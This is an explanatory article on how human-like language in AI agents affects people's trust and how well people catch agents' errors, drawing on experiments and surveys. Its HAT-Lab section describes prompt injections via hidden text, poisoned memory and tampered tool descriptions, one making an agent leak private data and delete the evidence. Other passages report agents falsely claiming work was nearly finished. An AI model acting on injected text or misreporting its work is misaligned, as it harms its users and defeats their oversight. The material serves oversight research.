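A manager approving an order may see little except the agent's explanation, such as "I've checked the stock levels and I'm confident we need 115 crates." A colleague who wrote that would be vouching for the number. If the same sentence from an agent makes the manager less likely to check the shop's sales, human-like language makes a bad order more likely to be approved.

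To find out whether it does, researchers have to separate three things: whether the manager attributes human traits to the agent, such as care or a conscience, whether she says she trusts it, and whether she relies on it in practice by approving the order unchecked. Questionnaires can measure the first two, but researchers have to observe her behaviour to measure the third.

### Computers as social actors

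In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them on the subject, and displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students then rated its performance on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. People tend to be kinder when an interviewer asks about himself than when someone else asks about him, and the students did the same with the computer. Those who used the same machine gave it an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who used the other. The program had no face or voice and never used the word "I".

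The Stanford researchers called their explanation "computers are social actors". They argued that human brains evolved when only living things showed rich social behaviour, so people respond automatically to social cues, even from a machine. This response differs from anthropomorphism, because a student could be polite to the computer without believing that it had feelings.

Another early paper from this research, *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, found that people considered a computer's praise of another computer more valid than its praise of itself, and that they treated different voices as separate agents. If this still holds, a principal may count one agent's approval of another's work as a second opinion, even when both run on the same model and tend to miss the same errors.

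The politeness effect may no longer hold. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, and the average score was 5.7 on both machines. The original had only about ten people in each group, so chance may have exaggerated its result. Heyselaar suggests instead that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, in which case the effect would fade for chatbots too. She also notes that people today may assume the two computers share data, so they may have been polite to both.

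Her participants were 23 years old on average. According to the preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, adults under 30 no longer respond to computers in this way, but older adults still do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. Many managers who approve agents' work are probably in the older group.

### Voice and the word "I"

Language models provide many more social cues than the Stanford computer did. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) lists use of the first person, human names and roles such as "tutor", simulated feelings and tone of voice. An agent that keeps notes can also bring up earlier conversations, for example by asking how a daughter's exam went. None of the experiments below varied this kind of memory, which probably matters more in an agent that someone uses every day than in a chatbot they use once.

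*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested two of these cues on 2,165 American adults. Participants asked an apparent chatbot 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and all received the same prewritten answers. Some only read the answers, while others also heard a computer-generated voice. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

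The voice made the system seem slightly more human-like, by about 0.17 standard deviations (calculated from the published test statistic). It also made the answers seem more accurate, although they were identical. The word "I" had no general effect, but it made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate. Overall, neither cue changed how trustworthy people found the system or how likely they were to say they would check its answers elsewhere.

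People who found the system more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy, and this correlation was strong. But a general liking for the system could produce both ratings. The voice raised ratings of human-likeness without detectably changing ratings of trustworthiness, though the increase was so small that any resulting change in trust would have been hard to detect.

In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied the same two cues with 1,530 people. The voice again made the system seem more human-like and more accurate, and "I" again had no general effect. Adults aged 18 to 26 gave lower ratings for human-likeness, trust and accuracy than older people did, but the voice affected them just as much. Young people may therefore be more sceptical of these systems but still respond to social cues.

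### Human-like design in six countries

In a larger test, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*) first asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes. On a rating scale, 75% placed it towards the "conscious" end. But when asked to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. A questionnaire can therefore record a belief that hardly anyone would raise unprompted. Far more people mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%) or the speed of the replies (23%).

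The researchers then ran an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The most human-like chatbot had a name, such as Alex, and a human emoji. It wrote informally, varied its response time, expressed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. The plainest one had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

Participants rated the human-like version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale. They also sent it about 0.25 standard deviations more messages. Each participant then played a trust game, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, with a reward at stake. The amounts entrusted to the two versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out an average effect as large as 0.2.

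The likely reason is that the human-like version didn't seem any more competent or intelligent than the plain one. Participants may have been judging whether the chatbot could do the job, and a name and an emoji weren't evidence that it could.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues emphasise differences between countries. For example, Brazilians reported more trust in more human-like versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one of them. This evidence is much weaker than the overall result. The study compared three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, making 108 comparisons. About five of these would look significant even if the design had no effect anywhere. The researchers call this part exploratory.

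The conversations were also short and were about everyday topics such as food. Nobody gave the chatbot a task or access to an account, so the result may not apply to an agent that manages someone's money.

### Warmth and competence

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied warmth and competence separately by giving Google's Gemini 2.0 different instructions. Fifty-eight people, mostly young adults, rated nine combinations of the two traits. Another 57 people rated combinations of affective empathy (appearing to share the user's feelings) and cognitive empathy (appearing to understand them). The table shows the change in average ratings, on a seven-point scale, from the lowest level of each trait to the highest.

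| Trait | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant effect |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, but it did not make the chatbot seem significantly more human. When the chatbot appeared to share the user's feelings, it seemed significantly more human, but trust did not rise significantly.

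Warmth raised trust in this experiment, whereas human-like design had no average effect on trust in the six-country experiment. Trust rose between minimal and medium warmth but barely changed between medium and maximal, so a company that makes an already polite agent even friendlier may gain little trust. Participants rated many versions in a row, which probably made the differences more noticeable, and the experiment measured only self-reported trust.

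### From stated trust to reliance

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured all three things in the same people. They asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer labelled as ChatGPT's, and let them change their first answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants, and 62% of it was right, about the same share as for participants' first answers. When the advice differed from their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

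People who considered ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general (correlation 0.25), but they did not take its advice more often. That correlation was −0.10, and the researchers found strong evidence that it was not positive. People who considered ChatGPT more intelligent did take its advice more often.

Stated trust predicted behaviour better, though imperfectly. Trust in ChatGPT's advice on this task had a correlation of 0.58 with following that advice, so it accounted for about a third of the variation between people. General trust accounted for about a sixth. We can therefore learn only a little about how often people will accept AI's work by asking them in a survey whether they trust it.

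This study compared people with different beliefs but did not try to change those beliefs. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) did vary the presentation, giving people advice from a panel of three AI advisers with or without a human-like appearance. The appearance did not change how much people relied on the advice or how accurate their decisions were.

Advice can also be persuasive without seeming reliable. In an exit survey for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated language models that were sometimes misleading 5.3 for persuasiveness but only 4.0 for reliability. Human advisers in the same role scored 4.4 and 3.8. The models might have been more persuasive because they were fluent, rather than because people believed they had good character.

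People can also rely on a system without trusting it. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 people who used chatbots every day. When an American medical student received investment advice containing an invented figure, he laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Many others also kept using chatbots after errors because the tools made them feel more capable. The researchers chose heavy users, so the sample would not include people who had stopped after a bad experience.

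### Agents that act

None of the experiments on human-like cues let the chatbot take actions for the user. Newer studies include agents that can take such actions, but they don't vary the cues, so they can't show how much of people's reliance comes from anthropomorphism.

In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), 73 people carried out tasks on a website's management system, in some cases with an agent that could create, change or delete content. People who could choose between the agent and the ordinary controls did not systematically avoid delegating the riskier operations. About half of the variation in how much they used the agent came from differences between people, not between tasks. Participants probably lose nothing when something is deleted from a test website, so they may be more careful with their own files.

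*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents. The participants were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding hidden defects varied substantially. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to which work needed further checking.

### Taking an agent's report as testimony

When a colleague says "I checked the dates", she is usually remembering something she did, and she may lose her reputation or her job if the claim is false. An agent's model instead generates its report from the text of the session, which often includes the results of its tool calls. Many reports are therefore true, but agents in the experiments described earlier sometimes reported success when they had failed, or left out unsafe actions.

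A business owner in the study by Beacock and colleagues asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. The chatbot told her several times that the work was nearly finished. Its progress reports looked like those of a junior colleague, but she had seen none of the slides. Ten hours before the meeting, the chatbot failed and she had to make the presentation herself. The false reports did more damage than an immediate refusal would have, because they left her less time to find another solution.

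The surrounding software's record of tool calls is better evidence than the model's summary because it shows which commands the agent actually ran. But the record helps only if people read it properly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that users missed small but important errors when shown a detailed display of an agent's steps. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster. It also made them more confident but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

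### Assuming that the agent is loyal

The second misunderstanding is about whose interests the agent serves. A musician in the study by Beacock and colleagues said, "It feels like the AI is invested in my growth." A friend who is invested in someone's growth will usually refuse to act against them, but a friendly manner doesn't stop an agent from doing so, because the agent may also follow instructions from its provider or from text written by a stranger.

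Users often can't see the standing instructions a provider gives its agent. A provider could use them to make a shopping agent favour its partners' products while the agent still talks warmly about the user's needs. These instructions can also protect people, for example by stopping an agent from helping its user commit fraud. In either case, the user is wrong to assume that the agent takes instructions only from them. Kadambi and colleagues cite work suggesting that people may disclose more to an AI system they consider a friend, although the information goes to the company that operates it.

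Li, Dai and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2026) tested what happens when a third party's text makes an agent act against its user. They gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with agents, such as choosing the best job candidate or managing a mailbox. The agents were under attack, in some cases through hidden text. In one example, a malicious email makes an agent leak private data and delete the evidence.

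Almost all participants (97.0%) said they trusted AI agents, and 75.3% felt confident they could recognise AI risks. But only 8.6% noticed that anything was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios because they focused on the agent's process and overlooked its content.

Li and colleagues suggest that people who have given an agent a task mostly want to know whether it is done, and are less likely to wonder about safety than when they receive an unexpected email. This would explain the result even if participants did not believe the agent was loyal. The researchers list anthropomorphism as another possible cause, but they did not compare friendly agents with plain ones, so they could not test it. Hidden attacks are also hard to spot, so the low detection rate doesn't prove that participants were careless.

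Agents can also serve the wrong person when there is no hidden text. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how people persuaded a vending agent built on Claude to give away goods and set prices to zero over three weeks, until the venture went broke.

The way companies describe agents may encourage people to assume that agents are loyal. Nass and his colleagues predicted in 1996 that people would treat computers as teammates, and some workplaces now call agents "teammates". *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) warns that this term makes it less clear who is accountable, because a machine does not have the stake in the relationship that a colleague has. The paper also considers "tool" misleading, since a tool does not start work on its own. It recommends that teams agree on explicit limits to what an agent may do.

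*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Marchegiani's philosophical argument that chatbots are likely to give people false beliefs about their human-like attributes, and that such beliefs reduce autonomy by weakening the link between what people intend and what they do. For example, someone who means to confide in a friend ends up giving personal information to a company. The argument is strongest when the false belief changes a decision, as it may in this example. It is weaker for factual advice, because people who considered ChatGPT more conscious did not follow its advice more often.

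### The case for human-like manners

People who refuse to use a reliable agent miss its benefits, and a familiar manner may help them start using it. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) argues that well-chosen human-like language can build trust and rapport. But it also cites evidence that such language raises expectations, so failures cause more anger and less satisfaction.

Anger over a mistake may not make people more careful. Colombatto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were slower to lower their trust in human-like agents after seeing them make errors. This is compatible with the finding about anger, since people can be angry with a system and keep using it. The business owner with the missing presentation told her chatbot, "I just cannot do this with you right now," but did not give it up.

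A more practical argument is that an agent can warn users in ordinary language. "I'm not sure whether you meant May or June" is easier to act on than a numerical confidence score. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cites research showing that expressions of uncertainty in AI outputs help reduce over-reliance.

How much an agent's warnings help depends on whether they flag its actual mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings, of which 20 are wrong, and expresses doubt about 100, including 16 of the wrong ones. A principal who checks only those 100 catches 80% of the errors with a tenth of the work of checking every booking. If the agent expressed doubt at random, checking 100 bookings would catch only about two errors, and the principal might feel safer about the other 900, which would contain about 18 errors.

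Even when an agent expresses doubt in the right places, this helps mainly with unintended errors, because an attacker who controls the agent through injected text can also tell it to sound certain. Warnings from outside the model avoid this problem, but Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because people took the warnings as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and made checking easy, for example by showing the date on the ticket next to the date the traveller had asked for.

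## Experiments on whether people notice an agent's errors

A traveller can easily see a wrong date if the ticket's date is shown next to the requested one, but they still have to look. A principal lowers *p* in the spread formula only by finding the bad message before the agent acts on it. Researchers can measure how often people find such errors by planting one in an agent's work and recording who notices.

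### From cockpits to language models

Automation leaves people with the job of watching for rare failures. *Looks Fine to Me* cites the work of Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that operators who no longer do a job by hand lose the practice they need to take over when the machine fails. Later studies found that reliable automation can make people monitor it less. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, credits the concept to Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who studied pilots.

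*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. For example, a traveller makes an error of commission by approving a booking for the wrong month, and an error of omission by forgetting to apply for a visa because the agent never mentioned it.

In medicine, one way to measure over-reliance on a system is to count how often a doctor first gives the right diagnosis and then changes it to match the system's wrong one. This measure doesn't work when someone hands an agent the whole task, because they never form a first answer. In the same research, asking people to decide before they see the system's recommendation reduces over-reliance, but someone who has to work out the answer first gains little by delegating.

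### When disagreeing takes effort

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people as evidence that mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias. In the experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and the participant marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand, so they controlled where the errors were.

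They varied three things at random:

- Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The others only had to reject it.
- The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions. Participants who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions because of the extra effort. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and this small difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

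The bonus made no clear difference, and neither did the first three suggestions. People who saw three wrong suggestions may not have noticed the errors, since the published procedure includes no feedback.

Participants with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. This evidence is weaker than the result on effort because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. They measured attitudes in a survey a week earlier, which only 1,230 of the participants had taken. Sceptics also wrongly rejected more correct suggestions, so they caught more errors partly because they rejected more suggestions overall.

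The type of error affected detection far more than any of the three treatments did. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so the results don't show whether participants missed these errors because they deferred to the AI or because they found the rules difficult.

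Many agents also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. Approving a purchase takes one click, while rejecting it means working out what the agent should have bought. Beck and colleagues propose having some people judge the suggestions and others correct them. Similarly, a company could let a manager reject an agent's order and have a colleague write the new one.

### HAT-Lab

Beck and colleagues tested people on single figures, but an agent may read several documents, use several tools and return a finished piece of work. Li and colleagues ran their experiment with corrupted agents, mentioned in the previous section, on a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), which gave participants a working email client, CVs and a full set of program files. Each participant did three of nine tasks, which took 20 to 25 minutes in total.

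The researchers secretly corrupted what the agent read, what it remembered or how it acted.

| Task | What the researchers corrupted | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Reading: hidden text in a job advertisement | Spelled "University" as "Universität" |
| Choose a job candidate | Reading: hidden text in a CV | Exaggerated the candidate's qualifications |
| Write a medical report | Reading: hidden text in a depression questionnaire | Reported a dangerously high score for a patient without severe depression |
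| Assess a programmer's code | Reading: a comment in the code | Misjudged the code |
| Answer a question from the web | Reading: a malicious web page | Turned off its search tool and invented citations |
| Suggest a software package | Memory: a false guide among its stored documents | Recommended a malicious package |
| Book a health appointment and a flight | Memory: details carried over between bookings | Put the user's heart surgery in the flight booking |
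| Answer email | Memory: a malicious email | Sent out private data and deleted the evidence |
| Compare transport options | Action: the description of a booking tool | Added $10 to a competitor's price |

The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In tests before the experiment, the attacks succeeded against this model 98.9% of the time, so almost every participant received corrupted work.

### What 8.6% and 2.7% mean

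Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" counted as having perceived the attack (8.6%). Those participants then described what had seemed wrong, and only those who correctly explained how the attack worked counted as having identified it (2.7%).

The useful number for preventing harm is probably between the two. A traveller who spots that a taxi price is $10 too high can avoid overpaying without knowing that someone tampered with a tool's description. But a participant who answered "unsure" because the agent's tone seemed odd had not found anything they could use to stop the attack.

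Both figures come from the group with the weakest warning, and stronger warnings produced higher rates. The paper also reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack. The 8.6% and the 28% are compatible if the first is a rate per task and the second is the share of people who noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and it gives two conflicting sets of group sizes.

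The researchers had no comparison group with an uncorrupted agent, so we don't know how many people would report something unusual when nothing was wrong. That missing figure matters because the reporting rate hardly depended on how visible the fault was. With the weakest warning, 6.3% of people reported something odd in the cover-letter task, where the misspelling was on the page, and 9.3% did so in the email task, where the agent had deleted the evidence. Perhaps few people looked closely in either task, or many of the reports came from a vague suspicion that people would have had about any agent.

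### Did experts do worse?

Li and colleagues describe an "expert's paradox", in which professionals with advanced technical skills noticed a smaller share of attacks than other participants did. With the weakest warning, the professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks and the others noticed 9.6%. In the software-package task, the figures were 0% and 8.1%.

The evidence for this paradox is thin. The first comparison involved 69 professionals and 114 others, so chance could easily explain a gap of under three percentage points. The researchers also gave the medicine and programming tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so experts may have faced harder attacks. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate did perceive fewer attacks than people with less education (4.6% against 10.7%). That gap is less likely to be due to chance, but it reflects education rather than skill at the task.

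Other experiments found the reverse. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers checked code written by an agent. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six were beginners and seven were advanced. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on easy identification tasks. The cadets had an 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice, and the public had an 18.2% chance.

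Expertise probably helps people notice faults in things they know how to judge, such as a program that mishandles refunds. It may help less when the fault is in the material the agent read, which a good programmer has no particular reason to inspect.

### Six ways of missing an attack

Li and colleagues identified six "cognitive failure modes", mainly from participants' comments:

- Task-focused tunnelling: people concentrate on the task and have no attention left for security. One participant missed the risk alerts because "I was more focused on solving problems".
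- Partial verification: people check the first few results and trust the rest if those are right.
- Utility override: people accept a known risk because the agent saves them so much work.
- Transparency preference: people take a security warning as a sign that the system is well run.
- Algorithmic adherence: people assume that an agent that performs well is also safe.
- Vigilance degradation: people check less after good experiences.

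The researchers also describe a typical sequence in which people check an agent less because it is useful, come to trust it more, and eventually stop judging its work. The experiment doesn't establish this, because nobody used the agents for long enough. Some of the habits are sensible in moderation. Checking the first five of 100 bookings is a reasonable way to find a fault that affects every booking, such as swapping the day and month. But if an attacker has altered only one booking, this check has a 5% chance of finding it.

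Participants who had little trust in the agent's output during a task noticed 23% of attacks, compared with 7% for those with more trust. Noticing something wrong would also lower trust, so this difference doesn't show that distrust helps people find attacks. The evidence on initial trust is inconsistent. Participants who noticed an attack had started with slightly less trust on average, but the groups with low and high initial trust both noticed about 8% of attacks. Initial confidence and self-reported checking made no difference either.

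### Which warnings helped

The researchers assigned each participant one of three warnings. The weakest was a notice at the start, which only 24% of its recipients later confirmed seeing. The second was a small reminder beside every response. The third was an alert that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped the task until the participant acknowledged it.

Participants perceived 8.6% of attacks when given the notice, 20.0% when given the reminder and 25.0% when given the alert. Correct identification appears to have risen from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert, though the paper labels these figures inconsistently.

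| Task | Perceived with a notice | Perceived with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Transport | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute these differences to the effort of checking, since a misspelt word is easy to find, while confirming a price or what happened to an email takes more work. This is plausible, but each percentage for the alert probably comes from about 20 people.

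The alert might also work less well in practice, because the researchers already knew which output was suspicious, whereas a provider would need software to detect attacks. If that software were reliable, it could often block the attack without asking the user. The constant reminder did almost as well and needs no such software, but people might learn to ignore it over months of use.

More than 90% of the participants who got the reminder or alert and noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future, but they might not behave that way. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in those tasks to 51% in the next three. This increased care may not last, however. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct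 code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### "Is this safe?" and "Is this done?"

Li and colleagues attribute the missed attacks to people asking whether a delegated task is done rather than whether it is safe. This helps attackers because the deception arrives as part of work that the user requested.

Interviews with 12 regular AI users in *Looks Fine to Me* support this account. One person said they cared only that "the end goal is achieved", whatever commands the agent ran. Another rarely looked at an agent's work "unless it is not working".

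HAT-Lab did not test the mechanism. To test it, researchers would need to show the same false information to some people as an unrequested message and to others as an agent's finished work. The tutorial also encouraged participants to concentrate on their task, which may have partly created the attitude the researchers describe.

### How people learn what to delegate

In everyday use, people also learn from experience which tasks they can leave to an agent. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 240 American adults. Each person was given ten questions on grammar, ten on travel planning and ten on the content of pictures, and could answer each question themselves or leave it to a simulated AI. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures, and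 varied the order of the tasks. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

People carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of a task, their first estimate in the next task was about 3 points higher. An agent that writes excellent emails may therefore get some undeserved trust when it starts to manage a bank account.

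The researchers compared each change of opinion with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In this experiment, the rule gives

change in belief = (*f* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*)

Here *m* is the current estimate of the AI's accuracy, *f* is 1 if its latest answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *t* is the number of answers seen so far in the task. *n* measures how firmly the person held their initial opinion, as if it rested on *n* earlier answers. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 70% and *n* is 9. If the first answer is wrong, the change is −0.7/10, so the estimate should fall to 63%.

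Participants changed their estimates by only about half as much as the rule required, which would leave the estimate in this example at about 66%. The researchers had calculated *n* by asking participants how one right or wrong answer would change their minds, so participants also changed their estimates less than their own predictions implied. Errors in those predictions could explain part of the gap, because noisy measurements make a relationship look weaker than it is.

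People delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. A 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegation by a little under 20%. Participants could only choose between the AI's answer and their own, and couldn't ask the AI to do the work and then check it. The AI's accuracy was also always the same within each subject area, so the results can't fully separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the subject.

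The most important difference from everyday use is that participants always learned whether the AI had been right, whereas a user may never learn that an agent overpaid or leaked an address. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and its user notices one error in ten. The user sees a failure in only 2% of tasks, so the agent seems 98% reliable. A user who counted every unnoticed error as a success would come to over-trust the agent, even if they followed Bayes' rule perfectly.

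### Did people have a fair chance?

In HAT-Lab's email task, the agent deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply. This left participants little evidence of the attack, so even a careful user could have missed it.

The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had a better chance of noticing errors because they could read and run the code, and the researchers told them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. They still missed 43 of 71 hidden defects, and for 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of that difference is the time the repair took. The share of defects they fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so no single figure describes how well people oversee agents.

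It is also unclear whether people would catch more errors if the assistant were human, because none of these experiments included a human assistant for comparison. A manager who asks a colleague for a shortlist doesn't usually reread every CV either. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of websites designed to manipulate visitors, offers a partial comparison, because the same people did eight tasks themselves and oversaw an agent on eight others. However, they oversaw the agent by watching a video of it, which may hold people's attention better than an agent working in the background.

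Comparing agents with human assistants helps to show whether people trust agents too much, but a cascade depends on how many errors get through, whoever made them. In the earlier example with *R* = 1.5, checking had to stop more than a third of bad messages to bring *R* below 1 and contain the outbreak. If principals stopped 8.6%, *R* would fall only to 1.37, and at 25% it would still be 1.13. At the programmers' rate of 39%, it would be 0.91. These rates come from different kinds of error, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of how much detection would have to improve.

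### Tasks with nothing at stake

Participants in HAT-Lab lost nothing if a fictional company hired the wrong person. People might check more carefully when their own money or a real patient is at risk, as several regular users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said they did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability.

Li and colleagues argue that awareness of danger doesn't help, because participants rated the medical attack as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But their sample questionnaire reveals the attack before asking how severe it is, so a high rating doesn't show that participants recognised the danger while they worked. The bonus in the experiment by Beck and colleagues also failed to help, but this isn't strong evidence either, since £0.75 for the top tenth is a small incentive.

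People may also be less careful at work than in an experiment. A manager may be handling other jobs too, although *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed evidence on whether time pressure increases reliance. An agent's longer history of success may matter more. One of the regular users described checking an AI system's work at first and then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to do a good job. Participants in HAT-Lab had less than half an hour with their agents, while an employee may approve an agent's work every day for a year before it makes a serious mistake.

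## Surveys and usage records: what people delegate and check

People who use agents for months decide which tasks to hand over and how closely to check the results. Researchers can ask about these choices in surveys or count them in the records that agent software keeps. Survey answers don't always match what people do. Records show what people did, but rarely why they did it or whether it was a mistake.

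### What people say they would delegate

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from travel to mental health. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.02 for an AI agent, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a team of both. Trust in the agent was highest for learning (3.33) and lowest for mental health (2.49).

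In 15% of answers, people wanted AI to do the entire task, and in 16% they wanted it to do none of it. They were keenest to hand over communication and travel, where 25% and 21% of answers, respectively, were for the entire task. An agent's mistakes easily reach other people in these areas, because an email or a booking goes to someone else or to their agent. After adjustment for trust and other factors, people who worried more about privacy were no less keen to delegate.

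Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to describe how they would want AI to do the task. They conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming one. However, only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly included a right to review, approve or override. Others may have wanted this too but not mentioned it, since the researchers did not ask about approval.

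The tasks were hypothetical, with no measure of how reliably an agent would do them. Most participants (88%) considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI.

### Errors or overstepped authority?

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, the software from *Agents of Chaos*, for five everyday tasks. The students had used chatbots but had little experience with agents. They rated each task on five-point scales.

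| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students objected more to the agent acting without permission than to its errors. All 20 mentioned that it had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview, although most considered the email itself adequate or good. Eight were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without being asked to.

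Yet the email task was to draft *and send* a message. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. In that case, at least, the agent had followed its instructions, which didn't include a review. Email also had the lowest success score, so some of the lost trust may have come from the quality of the work.

Checking the assignment had the highest stakes, but few students wanted the agent to ask first, probably because the agent only identified the right file and left them to submit it. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to approve actions that they can't undo and that others will see. But the two tasks differ in several other ways, and every student did them in the same order. The sessions lasted only about 45 minutes, too short to show whether the students would still read the previews after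 a hundred emails.

### What programmers say they check

Programmers have had more time to form habits. While changing code, a programming agent also runs commands and reads files. Those actions can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. The software may therefore show a permission prompt, a request that the user approve an action before the agent takes it.

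*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This measure is broad, because it would count a developer who routinely approves requests to read files but carefully checks every command that deletes them.

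Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Knowing about the danger evidently did not make them careful, but it may not be why they reviewed less closely. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also see more approval prompts. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses mentioned limits on agents' actions, a clear view of those actions or a way to reverse them.

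Wu and colleagues found that autonomy varied more between developers than between activities, whereas the students' trust depended heavily on the task. These results are compatible because the developers' activities were all part of making software, while the students' tasks ranged from searching a folder to writing to a professor.

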